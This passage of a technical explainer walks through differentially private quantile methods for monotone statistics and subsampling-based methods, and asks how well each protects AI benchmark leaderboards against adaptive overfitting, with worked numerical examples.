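The same argument with Z and Z′ exchanged gives the other half:

(1 − p) · F′(v) ≤ F(v) ≤ F′(v)/(1 − p).

The limit can be checked by hand on a dataset of three items. Suppose each item enters the subsample independently with probability p = 0.2, and the losses are (1, 1, 0) on one dataset and (1, 0, 0) on its neighbour. A subsample of the first dataset has a total loss of zero if it leaves out both items with loss 1, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A subsample of the second has a total loss of zero if it leaves out the one item with loss 1, which has probability 0.8. The ratio is 0.8/0.64 = 1.25, exactly the limit of 1/(1 − 0.2). For a total loss of at most 1, the probabilities are 0.96 and 1, and their ratio of about 1.04 is well within the limit.

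The second step needs monotonicity, and the result can fail completely without it. Suppose we divided each subsample's total loss by the number of items in it instead of by the fixed number pn. This average can fall when an item is added. If one item has loss 0 and all the others have loss 1, the average is below 1 whenever the subsample includes the item with loss 0, which happens with probability 0.2. If we replace that item with another of loss 1, the probability of an average below 1 becomes zero. No finite multiple of zero equals 0.2, so the published result could reveal the item.

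The limit on the ratio also explains why the rungs are unevenly spaced. In the three-item example, one replacement moved a probability by 16 percentage points, so a ladder with a rung at every percentile could shift by 16 rungs. A probability of 1%, by contrast, can rise to at most 1.25%. If the ladder's levels shrink by a constant factor, a replacement moves every value by at most one rung. For instance, if v is the rung at 73% for Z, then 73% of the subsamples of Z have values at or below v. At least 0.8 × 73%, or 58%, of the subsamples of Z′ must also have values at or below v, so the rung at 53% for Z′ is no higher than v.

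Brown and colleagues call this property **interleaving**. If q(1), q(2), … are the rungs for Z from the bottom up, and q′(1), q′(2), … are those for Z′, then

q′(i) ≤ q(i + 1) ≤ q′(i + 2).

The server can only estimate the distribution from a finite number of subsamples. It must draw enough of them for interleaving to hold except with probability δ. This takes many subsamples because the lowest rungs correspond to rare events.

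### Picking a value by its rank

Brown and colleagues give two rules for the final step. **Median-of-quantiles** applies when the statistic has a finite number of possible values, such as a loss capped at 100% and rounded to a whole percentage point. Capping and rounding leave a statistic monotone. The rule uses the exponential mechanism, a standard private method of choosing from a list. Each possible value gets a weight that shrinks with its distance in rungs from the middle of the ladder, and the server picks a value at random with probability proportional to its weight. With ε = 1, a value ten rungs from the middle has about 1/150 of the weight of a value at the middle. Interleaving ensures that replacing an item changes each distance by at most one rung, so the probabilities barely change.

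The ladder needs (4/ε) · log(κ/β) rungs, where κ is the number of possible values and β is the acceptable probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − β, the published value then lies between the smallest and largest values found on the subsamples.

Losses in whole percentage points have 101 possible values, and with ε = 1 and β = 5% the ladder has 31 rungs. With p = 0.05, the lowest rung is at about 10%, and about six million subsamples are enough for δ to be one in a million. With p = 0.2, the subsamples are four times as large, but the lowest rung is at 0.007%, and the same calculation gives nearly two trillion subsamples.

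In this example, the middle rung of the ladder also falls below the middle of the distribution, at about 32% for p = 0.05 and below 1% for p = 0.2, so the rule favours low values. This does little harm if nearly all subsamples give almost the same value, as the accuracy theorems require.

Repeated values can cause trouble for methods of this kind. *Private Quantiles Estimation in the Presence of Atoms* (Lalanne, Gastaud and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which every data point is 0 and the standard method searches for the median between −1 and 1. The method returns a uniformly random number from that range, however many data points there are. This happens because it weights each gap between neighbouring data points by its length, and the correct answer lies in a gap of length zero, so it gets no weight. Choosing from a finite list of values avoids this, as long as a repeated value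 is scored by whichever of its positions in the sorted data is nearest the middle.

### Averaging the rungs, or refusing to answer

**Average-of-quantiles** works even if the statistic has no upper limit, but the user must set in advance a tolerance α for how closely the subsamples should agree. The server first tests for this agreement by removing equal numbers of rungs from the top and bottom of the ladder until the remaining rungs span at most α. If this takes only a few removals, most of the rungs are within α of each other.

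Replacing one item changes the number of removals by at most one. The server adds Laplace noise to this number and continues only if the result is below about a quarter of the number of rungs. Otherwise it refuses to answer. Because of the noise, a refusal reveals little about any single item, but it uses up privacy budget just as an answer would.

If the test succeeds, the server averages a quarter of the rungs, taken from the part that spans at most α. Replacing an item may shift all of these rungs, but the ladders before and after the replacement interleave, so most of the differences cancel, leaving only a few terms at the ends. With τ rungs in the ladder, the average moves by at most 16α/τ. The server adds Laplace noise proportional to that limit and publishes the result.

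The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, truncated so that the noise never exceeds α in magnitude. Any sharp cut-off causes a privacy problem, but this one is far enough out for the allowance δ to cover it. If all subsample values lie within α of one another, the published number is at most α below the smallest value or α above the largest.

### The smallest loss in a class of models

The loss in the paper's main application is the smallest that any model in a class can achieve. Suppose a scientist wants to know how well the best linear model could predict a person's income from 50 other facts. The class contains every possible choice of coefficients, and the quantity of interest is

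L* = min L_P(f), over all models f in the class.

The statistic for a subsample is the smallest total loss that any model in the class achieves on the included items, divided by pn. To compute it, the server has to fit a model to each subsample, and the best model may differ between subsamples.

This statistic is monotone as long as losses can't be negative. A new item adds zero or more to every model's total, so the smallest total can't go down. For example, suppose the class has only two models, and their losses on three items are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The smaller total is 0 on the first item alone, 1 on the first two, and 1 on all three.

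Brown and colleagues assume that the items are independent draws from the population and that, without privacy, the smallest loss on a sample converges to L* at a certain rate. Their theorem then guarantees an (ε, δ)-differentially private estimate within α of L*, except with probability δ, if the number of items n is at least a constant times

N(α/8)/p + ((K + L*²)/α²) · [ log(1/δ)/ε + log(1/δ)/p + log((1/p) · log(1/δ))/p ].

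N(α/8) is roughly the number of items that an ordinary estimate needs to come within α/8 of L*. It depends on how complex the class is, and for linear regression it grows with the number of coefficients. N(α/8) must be divided by p because each subsample contains only about pn items.

K measures how much the smallest loss varies by chance from sample to sample. L*² appears because the number of items in a subsample also varies, while the divisor pn is fixed. If a subsample is 5% larger than expected, its loss comes out about 5% too high. The expression in square brackets comes from requiring every subsample to be accurate at the same time. If the server draws T subsamples, this expression is of order log(T/δ)/p, and substituting the T that the ladder requires gives the three terms.

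The privacy guarantee requires a monotone statistic but not the assumptions about the population. In practice, fitting procedures often stop slightly short of the true minimum. If a procedure does worse on a small subsample than on a larger one that contains it, the computed loss may fall when an item is added, which would violate monotonicity. Brown and colleagues therefore add a small penalty for each included item, at least as large as the possible fitting error, and subtract the expected total penalty at the end. To keep the estimate accurate, the fitting error must be no more than about α/√(pn). If the error is larger than the penalty, the proof of privacy no longer applies.

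A related theorem covers the simpler task of deciding whether the smallest loss is below α or above 2α. The statistic then has only two possible values, and median-of-quantiles needs a ladder of only about 15 rungs, instead of the 31 in the earlier example.

The other applications are also problems in statistics, such as estimating an eigenvalue of a covariance matrix or the effect of one variable in a regression that controls for many others. *Privately Estimating Monotone Statistics in Polynomial Time* is a theoretical paper on privacy and has no experiments.

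### Less data for more computation

The inclusion probability p controls the trade between data and computation. If p = t/k, where k is still (1/ε) · log(1/δ), the main term in the number of items becomes N · k/t. This is t times smaller than for subsample-and-aggregate. The running time grows like e^O(t), an exponential in some constant multiple of t. The following table compares the methods, leaving out constants (including those in the exponents) and smaller terms:

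| Method | Statistics covered | Items needed | Evaluations | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsample-and-aggregate | any | N · k | k | k |
| Linder and colleagues | any with finitely many values | N + k | nᵏ | nᵏ |
| Steinke and Steinke | any with finitely many values | N · k/t | eᵗ | nᵏ |
| Brown and colleagues | monotone | N · k/t | eᵗ | eᵗ |

If ε = 0.1, then k is about 138. For a regression with N = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, subsample-and-aggregate needs 138,000 items and the new method with t = 5 needs about 28,000. Because 5 is close to the logarithm of 138, the running time here is polynomial in k, which explains the polynomial time in the paper's title.

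The constants matter in practice, though. The proof for average-of-quantiles uses a ladder of about 32k rungs, and the number of subsamples then grows roughly like e to the power 100t, so even t = 1 would take more than 10⁴⁰. A more careful analysis might shorten the ladder a good deal, but nobody could run this rule at such settings with the current formulas. Median-of-quantiles has a shorter ladder when there are few possible values, and the six million subsamples in the earlier example are feasible if each evaluation is quick.

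Brown and colleagues prove that the number of evaluations must grow exponentially for some statistics if a method treats the statistic as a black box. Any such method that is private for all monotone statistics, and reasonably accurate with N/p items, must evaluate some of them at least e^Ω(pk) times, where Ω(pk) means some positive constant times pk. Here k may be smaller if the statistic has few possible values. With p = t/k the bound is e^Ω(t), so their method is optimal up to the constant in the exponent.

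The proof hides a few unusual items in a dataset. Imagine two kinds of items, red and blue, that look alike to the algorithm. The statistic is 0 on fewer than N items. On larger sets it takes a low value if all the items are red and a high value if any of them is blue. Now compare two datasets:

- One contains only red items, so an accurate method must publish the low value.
- The other is the same except that 50 red items have been replaced with blue ones. Every large subset that includes a blue item gives the high value, just as it would if the whole dataset were blue.

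To detect that the second dataset is mostly red, the algorithm has to find a subset of at least N items with no blue ones. If the subset must contain a fifth of the data, its chance of avoiding all 50 blue items is about 0.8⁵⁰, or one in 70,000. An algorithm that makes far fewer than 70,000 evaluations will almost certainly see only high values and publish the high value. But the two datasets differ in only 50 items, and if ε is small enough, a private algorithm's output cannot change so completely between them. The algorithm must therefore give up accuracy or privacy, or make more evaluations.

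This lower bound applies only to methods that can't use the statistic's formula. When the formula is known, a method may need far fewer items, and Brown and colleagues expect a private estimate of one fixed model's loss to need very few additional items.

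## Does that method suit the score of a submitted model?

Applied to a benchmark, the method treats each test item as a data point and the number the evaluator publishes as the statistic. The evaluator runs a submitted model once on all n items and stores the n losses. Evaluating a subsample then only requires adding stored losses, so millions of subsamples take seconds or minutes. Computing time therefore matters much less than in a regression, where every subsample needs a new fit. The method's suitability depends instead on how far one item can move the published number, and whether anyone knows that in advance.

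### The score of one model

It is a well-known result that Laplace noise with scale 1/(nε) is enough to make an ordinary score ε-differentially private, because the average of n losses between 0 and 1 has sensitivity 1/n. Brown and colleagues built their method for a harder task, estimating the smallest loss in a large class of models when the best model is unknown. Scoring a submitted model doesn't involve that difficulty, because the model is already specified.

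To see how much accuracy the more general method would lose, suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, a model gets 200 of them wrong, ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001. With Laplace noise, whose guarantee doesn't use δ, the scale is 1/(1,000 × 1) = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. The published loss is then off by 0.1 points on average and by more than 0.3 points one time in twenty.

With losses rounded to whole percentage points and p = 0.05, median-of-quantiles uses 31 rungs and six million subsamples, as in the earlier example. Each subsample has about 50 items.

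1. Each wrong answer in a subsample adds 1/50, or two points, to its loss. A subsample contains 10 of the 200 wrong answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.1. The subsample losses therefore scatter around 20% with a standard deviation of 6.2 points.
2. The middle rung is at about the 32nd percentile of these losses, which is eight wrong answers, or 16%. Weighting all 101 values by their distance from the middle gives 16%, 17% or 18% about 85% of the time.

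The leaderboard would usually show a model with 80% accuracy at 82% to 84%. The average error is 3.5 points. The theorem guarantees only that the published value lies between the smallest and largest subsample losses, which range from zero to nearly 60% across six million subsamples.

An evaluator could tune p. With p = 0.03, the middle rung is close to the median, most of the bias disappears, and the average error falls to about two points, which is still twenty times the error from Laplace noise.

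Average-of-quantiles does worse.

1. The algorithm halves ε and divides δ by three to pay for its separate steps. The ladder then has (16/0.5) · ln(3,000,000) = 32 × 14.9, or about 478 rungs.
2. With p = 0.05 the lowest of 478 rungs is at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and estimating it would take around 10³⁶ subsamples. With p = 0.01 it would take two trillion. With p = 0.005 the lowest rung is at 3%, and seven billion subsamples are enough, but each has only about five items.
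3. One wrong answer among five items counts for 20 points, so the subsample losses are 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. About 37% of them are zero.
4. Suppose the evaluator sets the tolerance at five points. Rungs then agree only if they are equal, and the server has to remove 134 rungs from each end before the rest are all zero. It answers only if that number, plus Laplace noise with a scale of 2, is at most about 118. It refuses more than 99.9% of the time.

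If a better model gets only 100 answers wrong, 61% of the subsamples contain no wrong answers. The server needs to remove only 67 rungs, passes its own test, and publishes a loss of about zero, which is a perfect score for a model with 90% accuracy. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees accuracy only when all the subsample losses agree to within the tolerance.

| Method | Items per subsample | Subsamples | Published loss when the test loss is 20% |
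|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise | all 1,000 items, used once | none | 20%, off by 0.1 points on average |
| Median-of-quantiles, p = 0.05 | 50 | 6 million | usually 16% to 18%, off by 3.5 points on average |
| Median-of-quantiles, p = 0.03 | 30 | 2.4 million | usually 17% to 23%, off by 2 points on average |
| Average-of-quantiles, tolerance of 5 points | 5 | 7 billion | almost always a refusal |

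The constants in these calculations are not optimised, but even if average-of-quantiles needed only a tenth as many rungs, its subsamples could hold only about 50 items, and the standard deviation of their losses would still be six points. Even at p = 0.25, the largest value the theorems allow, the standard deviation is 2.4 points, so a billion subsamples would cover a range of nearly 30 points. The method loses most of the precision of 1,000 items in order to protect against items of unknown influence, although each item is known to change the score by at most 0.1 points.

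### The best of several models

Now suppose the evaluator publishes only the smallest loss among the models submitted so far. This looks more like the problem Brown and colleagues solved, and the smallest loss is monotone for the same reason as their statistic.

Simple noise is enough here too, though. If replacing an item moves every model's average by at most 1/n, it also moves the smallest average by at most 1/n, so the Laplace scale is still 0.1 points however many models there are.

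Luck also inflates the best score much more on a small subsample than on the full test set. Among the 100 coin-flipping guessers, the best one gets about 54% on the full 1,000 items. On 50 items, each guesser's score has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and the best of the 100 gets about 68%. A method that takes the best result on each small subsample would have this larger error.

There is a more basic mismatch as well. The theorem fixes the class of models in advance and assumes that the smallest loss on a random sample is close to the smallest population loss. On a leaderboard, the class grows in response to the published results. Allouah and Duchi define the target for this situation. After t submissions it is

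V_t = min L_P(f_s), over s = 1, …, t,

where each model f_s may depend on everything published before it. A valid leaderboard has to estimate V_t accurately in every round, with high probability for all rounds together.

The majority vote shows why the difference matters. If the guessers get exact scores, the vote reaches a test loss of 40%, although every submitted model has a population loss of 50%. An accurate private estimate of the smallest test loss would be about 40%. Making that estimate private doesn't help, because the overfitting came from the 100 exact scores released before it.

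### The difference between two models

Leaderboard readers often want to know whether one model beats another. The difference between the two models' losses isn't monotone, because a new item that only one model solves raises or lowers it depending on which model that is.

One model's lead over another does split into two monotone parts. Suppose that, on a benchmark of 1,000 items, model A solves 60 that model B misses, and B solves 50 that A misses. Each count can only grow when an item is added, and A's lead is (60 − 50)/1,000, or one point. An evaluator could run median-of-quantiles on each count and subtract. But a subsample of 50 items contains only about three items of the first kind and two or three of the second, far too few to detect a one-point lead.

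Adding noise directly to the difference is easier. Replacing an item that only A solves with one that only B solves changes the difference by 2/n, so the Laplace scale is 0.2 points at ε = 1. The sampling error of the difference is about one point, several times larger than the noise. Adding noise to the two counts separately and then subtracting gives the same privacy guarantee, but the noise in the difference has √2 times the standard deviation.

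Brown and colleagues face a similar problem when they test whether a regression coefficient is positive, negative or close to zero. They estimate the smallest achievable loss under each of the three hypotheses, spending a third of ε on each, and compare the published values instead of computing differences inside the black box. Each loss is monotone by itself.

### Costs and unbounded losses

A black-box method could be worth using when the sensitivity has no useful limit. *Beyond Local Sensitivity via Down Sensitivity* gives the simplest example, the maximum of a list, which one extra entry can raise by any amount. Benchmarks for AI agents have statistics like this, because an agent that gets stuck in a loop can run up a very large bill on a single task.

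Whether the quantile method applies depends on whether a new item can lower the number:

| Published number | Can a new item lower it? |
|---|---|
| Total cost of all items | no |
| Highest cost of any item | no |
| Tenth-highest cost | no |
| Median cost | yes, if the item is cheap |
| Cost per solved item | yes, if the model solves the item cheaply |
| Total negative log-probability of the right answers | no |
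| Rating fitted to wins and losses | yes, if the new result is a loss |

An agent that spends $0.50 on each of 999 tasks and $500 on the last one averages $1.00 per task. If the evaluator allows for costs up to $500, Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a scale of $0.50, half the average. Capping each cost at $5 reduces the scale to half a cent, but the evaluator must choose the cap without looking at the data, and the published average drops to about $0.50.

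With p = 0.05, only one subsample in twenty includes the expensive task. The ladder's second-highest rung is at 93%, so every rung except the top one stays near $0.50, and median-of-quantiles would probably publish a value close to that. The method needs a finite list of possible values but is much less sensitive than Laplace noise to how far the list extends. It still misses half of the actual spending. No private method can avoid this, because that half comes from one item and privacy limits how much one item can affect the result. A figure of $0.50 may be enough for an evaluator who wants to know the typical cost, but not for one who has to pay the bill.

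For totals, *Shifted Inverse* (Fang, Dong and Yi, 2022) offers a more specialised alternative to the quantile method. A version of its mechanism runs in polynomial time for several common monotone statistics, including sums and values of a given rank. Anyone publishing a total cost would have to compare the quantile method with this mechanism as well as with a cap.

Log-probability losses cause less trouble in practice. A model that gives the right answer a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8 on that item, and a probability of zero makes the loss infinite. But if the evaluator caps losses at 20, the noise on an average over 1,000 items has a scale of 0.02. That noise is small when typical losses are around 1, and few answers will reach the cap.

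### Fitted ratings

Some leaderboards publish ratings instead of averages. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A **Bradley–Terry model** then gives each model i a rating θᵢ such that i beats j with probability

1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

The data points are now votes. The ratings must be fitted jointly, so one vote can affect all of them, and there is no simple formula for how much. A model that has won all its comparisons has no finite best-fitting rating until it loses one.

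*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) shows that removing two votes, 0.003% of the data, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena from GPT-4-1106-preview to GPT-4-0125-preview. GPT-4-0125-preview had lost both votes to a much weaker model.

This limits what any private method can do. Suppose a method with ε = 0.1 picks the right winner with 90% probability on one set of votes. On a set that differs in two votes, it must still pick the same model with at least 88% probability, even if the fitted winner has changed. A private leaderboard would have to treat such a close result as a tie, which seems right.

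A rating isn't monotone, so the quantile method can't estimate it directly. Steinke and Steinke's method doesn't require monotonicity. To answer "is model A rated above model B?", their simplest scheme would split the votes into 16 parts and fit the ratings 120 times, once for each pair of parts. With so few parts, finding the smallest set to remove is easy. The scheme guarantees nothing about the result if different pairs give different answers, as they would when the two models' ratings are close.

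The regression work of Brown and colleagues suggests another way, which turns a parameter into a series of losses:

1. Divide the possible values of the parameter into intervals.
2. For each interval, find the smallest total loss that the fit can achieve when the parameter must lie there and all the others are free.
3. Estimate each of these losses privately and choose the interval with the smallest one.

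The losses in step 2 are monotone even though the parameter isn't. A Bradley–Terry rating is a parameter of this kind, and the usual loss for fitting it is never negative, so the privacy argument would apply to it too. But accuracy depends on conditions that Brown and colleagues verify for linear regression with normally distributed data, not for votes between language models.

### What each release costs

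None of these methods changes how privacy losses add up. If an evaluator again divides a total ε of 1 equally among 100 scores, the Laplace noise on each score has a scale of ten points.

At the same ε of 0.01 per score, median-of-quantiles needs a ladder of (4/0.01) · ln(101/0.05), or 3,045 rungs. To keep the lowest rung near 10%, as in the earlier example, p must fall to about 0.0005. A subsample of a 1,000-item benchmark would then contain half an item on average. The allowances for rare failures also add up to 100 times the δ of a single score.

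Sharper accounting helps both methods equally, since it depends only on the ε and δ of each release. Drawing a new subsample each time doesn't renew the budget, because every subsample comes from the same test set.

### Announcing only a winner

An evaluator can use less of the privacy budget by publishing less. Suppose a buyer is choosing among 100 finished models and only needs the name of the best one. The evaluator's task is then **private selection**, which means choosing from a list of scored candidates without revealing much about the data behind the scores.

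The worst option is a version of randomised response described in *Private Selection with Heterogeneous Sensitivities* (2025). It names the best of k candidates with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With 100 candidates and ε = 1, it chooses almost at random, naming the best one only 2.7% of the time.

A popular alternative is **report-noisy-max**, which adds noise to every score and releases only the name of the model with the highest noisy score. For ordinary benchmark scores, a Laplace scale of 2/(nε) is enough for any number of models, which is 0.2 points here. The largest boost from noise among the 100 models is about 0.9 points, so the winner's true score should be within a point or two of the best. Publishing all 100 scores under the same privacy budget would require the ten-point noise.

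Report-noisy-max needs to know each score's sensitivity. Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, require only that each candidate's score comes from some ε₁-differentially private procedure, which may be a black box. Running all K procedures and publishing the best result can cost Kε₁. Liu and Talwar avoid this by making the number of runs random:

1. Pick a candidate at random, run its private procedure, and add the result to a list.
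2. With a small probability γ, stop and publish the highest-scoring result on the list, along with the name of its candidate.
3. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The whole procedure is 3ε₁-differentially private, whatever the number of candidates. For a particular result x, let u be the probability that a single run produces x, v the probability that a run produces something better, and w = u + v. Adding up over all possible stopping times gives

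Pr[publish x] = γu / [ (γ + (1 − γ)v) · (γ + (1 − γ)w) ].

Replacing one item changes u, v and w by a factor of at most e^ε₁ each, and γ doesn't depend on the data. The numerator and the two brackets therefore each change by at most that factor, so the total change is at most a factor of e^(3ε₁). If the evaluator knows in advance what score is good enough, stopping at the first result that reaches it has a privacy loss of only 2ε₁.

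Brown and colleagues use this procedure to choose among their intervals, and they estimate the loss for each interval with median-of-quantiles. They draw the subsamples once and reuse them for every candidate, so only the final random pick is new in each run. Their main version repeats the whole selection 50 · ln(1/β) times, where β is the probability of failure, and takes the median of the chosen intervals. For β = 5%, that means 150 repetitions, and each private loss estimate gets only 1/450 of the total ε. Another version selects once and gives each estimate a third of the total. Which version is faster depends on the settings.

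For ordinary scores, the random-stopping procedure is worse than report-noisy-max. With a total ε of 1, each run gets ε₁ = 1/3 and noise with a scale of 0.3 points. Under Liu and Talwar's bound, an evaluator needs γ = 1/4,000, or 4,000 runs on average, to be 95% sure of a result at least as good as the best model's exact score. The largest of 4,000 noise values is about 2.5 points, so a slightly weaker model could easily win by luck, and its published score would be too high. A valid score for the winner requires a separate release, which uses more of the privacy budget.

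Random stopping is useful when the candidates' scores are hard to make private, as with ratings or uncapped costs. It selects a good result, which may not come from the best candidate. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026) makes this point about training, where choosing the model with the best test result doesn't necessarily identify the best training settings.

If the candidate models are fixed and nobody will use the test items again, an evaluator hardly needs privacy, because the bias from picking the best of 100 fixed models is mild. Private selection is more useful when later competitions must use the same items. Liu and Talwar count a whole selection as roughly one adaptive query, however many candidates it compares. But if the losers revise their models after the announcement and enter again, the next selection uses more of the privacy budget.

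## Can random subsampling protect a test set without added noise?

The private servers described so far all add randomness before they publish, either as noise on a score or as a random choice among candidates. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2024) shows that a server can skip this step if each answer depends on only a few randomly drawn items and has few possible values. The random draw then protects the test set in place of the added noise. Brown and colleagues also use random subsamples, but they draw so many that the randomness from sampling averages out, and they still need a private release at the end.

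### A score made of votes

To score a model, Blanc's server does the following:

1. Draw one of the n test items at random, each with the same probability.
2. Turn the model's loss on that item into a vote. A loss of 1 gives the vote "wrong", a loss of 0 gives "right", and a loss of 0.3 gives "wrong" with probability 30%.
3. Put the item back and repeat until there are m votes.
4. Publish the share of "right" votes.

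The published score equals the exact test score s on average, but the random draws make it vary with a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s)/m). With m = 400, this is 2.5 percentage points for a model that scores 50% and 2.0 points for one that scores 80%.

Now let the 100 coin-flipping guessers take the 1,000-item benchmark again, with 400 votes per score.

1. The guessers' exact scores have a standard deviation of 1.58 points. The draws add 2.5 points, so the scores the attacker sees have a standard deviation of √(1.58² + 2.5²) = 2.96 points.
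2. As with Gaussian noise, the attacker reverses some guessers by mistake, and the average lead falls from 1.26 points to 1.26 × 1.58/2.96 = 0.67 points.
3. On any given test item, an average of 50.67 of the 100 guessers are now right. That is 0.13 standard deviations above half, so the majority is right with probability 0.55.

Subsampling lowers the majority vote's expected score from about 60% to about 55%. It also adds 2.5 points of random error to the score of an honest model near 50%, bringing that model's total error to 3.0 points. Gaussian noise of 2.7 points gave almost the same result. With either method, the attacker can bring the majority vote back to 60% by using about 350 guessers.

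### How much the votes reveal

Blanc's general theorem covers any sequence of T answers, each computed from a fresh random subsample. The t-th answer uses w_t items and has r_t possible values. Then

I(S; y₁, …, y_T) ≤ 4 · E[Σ w_t(r_t − 1)] / n.

Here S is the test set, y₁ to y_T are the answers, and the sum runs over all of them. I is the **mutual information**, the average amount by which the answers reduce uncertainty about the test items. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The expectation is needed because the developer may choose each w_t and r_t based on earlier answers.

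A single vote has w = 1 and r = 2, so on 1,000 items it reveals at most 4/1,000 of a nat. A score made of 400 votes reveals at most 1.6 nats, or 2.3 bits, while the exact score of a coin-flipping guesser reveals about 6 bits. The bound is loose in this case, since the 400 votes reveal only about a quarter of a bit.

A vote reveals little because someone who sees only a random half of the test set can predict it almost as well as someone who sees all of it. Suppose the model fails on a share p of all n items and a share q of the visible half. The penalty for predicting with q instead of p, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is roughly (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)). Since (p − q)² averages about p(1 − p)/n, the average penalty is about 1/(2n) whatever the model's score. If the visible half contains no failures, the prediction must still allow a small chance of one, because otherwise the penalty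 could be infinite.

Little information about the items means little room for overfitting. Write k for the number of submissions and β for the probability of failure. Blanc proves that the server is accurate if, up to constant factors,

n ≥ √(k · log(k/β) · log(1/β)) / τ² and m = log(k/β) / τ².

With probability at least 1 − β, every published score then differs from the model's population score s by at most the larger of τ√(s(1 − s)) and τ². This holds for adaptive submissions, and n grows with √k, as it does for Gaussian noise.

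As with Gaussian noise, the guarantee needs far more data than the example has. For 100 scores of 400 votes each on 1,000 items, the explicit bounds in Blanc's proof don't rule out any error, however large. They limit the typical gap for the final majority vote to five points only if the benchmark has about 17,000 items.

The organiser's budget is now a total number of votes, which needn't be split evenly. Blanc points out that an analyst can check the votes as they arrive and stop at any time, provided the total stays within the limit. Fifty votes are enough to show that a model at 30% is far below a leader at 90%, so the organiser can save the rest for closer comparisons.

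### Scores near 100%

When the best models solve almost every problem in a benchmark, a single point may separate them. Gaussian noise of 2.5 points would obscure that difference, because it is the same size at every score. Voting noise shrinks as the score approaches 0 or 100%. With 400 votes, it is 0.7 points for a model at 98% and 0.5 points for one at 99%.

The theorem's error limit shrinks in the same way. For τ = 0.05, it is 2.5 points at a score of 50%, 0.7 points at 98% and 0.25 points at 99.9%, where the τ² term sets the limit. Sampling error also shrinks near 0% and 100%, so 400 votes on 1,000 items raise the total error by a factor of about 1.9 at every score.

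Items with partial credit benefit less. If a model gets exactly half the credit on every item, its score has no sampling error, but step 2 still turns each of its losses into a coin flip.

### Why this is not differential privacy

If a model answers all 1,000 items correctly, every vote is "right" and the server always publishes 100%. If one item is then replaced with one that the model gets wrong, the server has a 33% chance of drawing that item at least once in 400 draws and publishing a lower score. A lower score was impossible on the original, neighbouring test set, so δ must be at least 0.33, whatever ε is. Even a single vote needs a δ of 1/n, which is too large to be useful. Blanc notes that a proof through differential privacy would cover only about n votes in total, whereas the information bound covers about n².

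A voting server can still keep the scores valid without keeping every item secret, because differential privacy guards against the worst possible replacement of an item, while overfitting depends on an average over all items. In the example, only one item in a thousand is so exposed, and learning its answer adds a tenth of a point to the score. If the model failed on many items, each one's effect on the votes would be hard to detect.

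An organiser who wants both can use a simple method from *Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Fish, Reyzin and Rubinstein, 2017), which draws one item and flips its yes-or-no answer with a small probability. If that probability is 5%, the perfect model gets a "wrong" vote 5% of the time, and replacing one item raises this only to 5.09%. A vote is then differentially private with ε of about 0.02. The flips make a score of 80% look like 77% on average, but the server can correct for this if it has the flipping rate. Averaging many flipped votes requires a larger test set under their analysis, because n grows with 1/τ³ instead of 1/τ².

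Blanc's result is also easy to confuse with **privacy amplification by subsampling**, in which a method that is already private becomes more so when it runs on a random subset. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, give the exact relation

e^ε′ = 1 + η(e^ε − 1),

where ε is the privacy loss of the original method, ε′ the loss after subsampling, and η the probability that the subset includes a given item. For 400 different items out of 1,000, η is 0.4, and an ε of 0.1 becomes 0.041.

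Subsampling saves computation but doesn't make scores more accurate. On 400 items, Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 has a scale of 2.5 points. Adding noise to the full 1,000-item score at ε = 0.041 gives a scale of 2.4 points, without the error from subsampling. Fish and colleagues' main method averages over a fresh random subsample and adds Laplace noise. It needs about as many test items as earlier noisy servers, but for k submissions it evaluates about k/τ² items in total instead of k^1.5/τ², ignoring logarithmic factors.

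Amplification can't produce a useful guarantee if the original method isn't private. An exact score satisfies the definition only with δ = 1, which is no guarantee at all. Computing the score on 400 draws with replacement reduces δ to 0.33, which is still too large to be useful and is the same value as in the example of the perfect model.

Subsampling counts as more private under weaker definitions of privacy. *Statistical Privacy* (Breutigam and Reischuk, 2025) uses a definition in which the adversary knows the distribution behind a dataset but not its entries, and under it subsampling compares well with added noise. The analysis covers only single queries, though, and a leaderboard has to answer many.

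### Medians for statistics that are not averages

The voting server works for average losses because each vote comes from one item. It can't produce a fitted rating, because a rating isn't defined for a single item. The transfer theorem is also harder to apply to ratings, since its guarantee weakens as sensitivity grows.

Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median*, avoid the problem with a form of subsample-and-aggregate. They split the test set once into blocks of b items and use the exponential mechanism to publish a value near the median of the block results. With high probability, the published value lies in the middle half of the distribution the statistic would have on b fresh items. This holds for all k statistics, even if the analyst chose each one after seeing the earlier answers.

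The statistic's sensitivity doesn't matter because the proof applies the transfer theorem to the share of blocks whose result is at most a given value v. With 100 blocks, replacing a whole block changes this share by at most 1/100, however much the statistic itself changes. The share among the existing blocks must therefore be close to the probability that a fresh block's result is at most v, so a value near the middle of the existing results is also near the middle of the distribution for a fresh block.

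The drawback of this method is that the blocks are small. Feldman and Steinke's simplest private median needs about 122 blocks for a single answer at ε = 1, with 101 possible values and a 5% chance of failure, so a benchmark of 1,000 items would have eight items per block. They note that small blocks increase the bias when estimating the smallest loss in a class of models, but the method can still perform better if results vary little between blocks.

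Blanc's variant replaces the private median with a binary search. The server splits the items into groups and might first test whether the answer is at least 50%. For each group, it draws a random subsample of w items, computes the statistic and records a yes or no vote. The majority decides whether to test 25% or 75% next, and seven rounds narrow the answer to one of 101 values. No step is differentially private in a useful sense. The proof relies instead on each vote being a yes-or-no answer from a random subsample.

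The two methods need similar numbers of items. For 100 submissions, 101 possible values and a 5% chance of failure, the formulas give about 211b items for Feldman and Steinke's method and 196w for Blanc's, leaving out constants that neither theorem states. If each block (b) or subsample (w) has 50 items, both methods need around 10,000. Blanc's method needs fewer items when only a few of the statistics require large subsamples.

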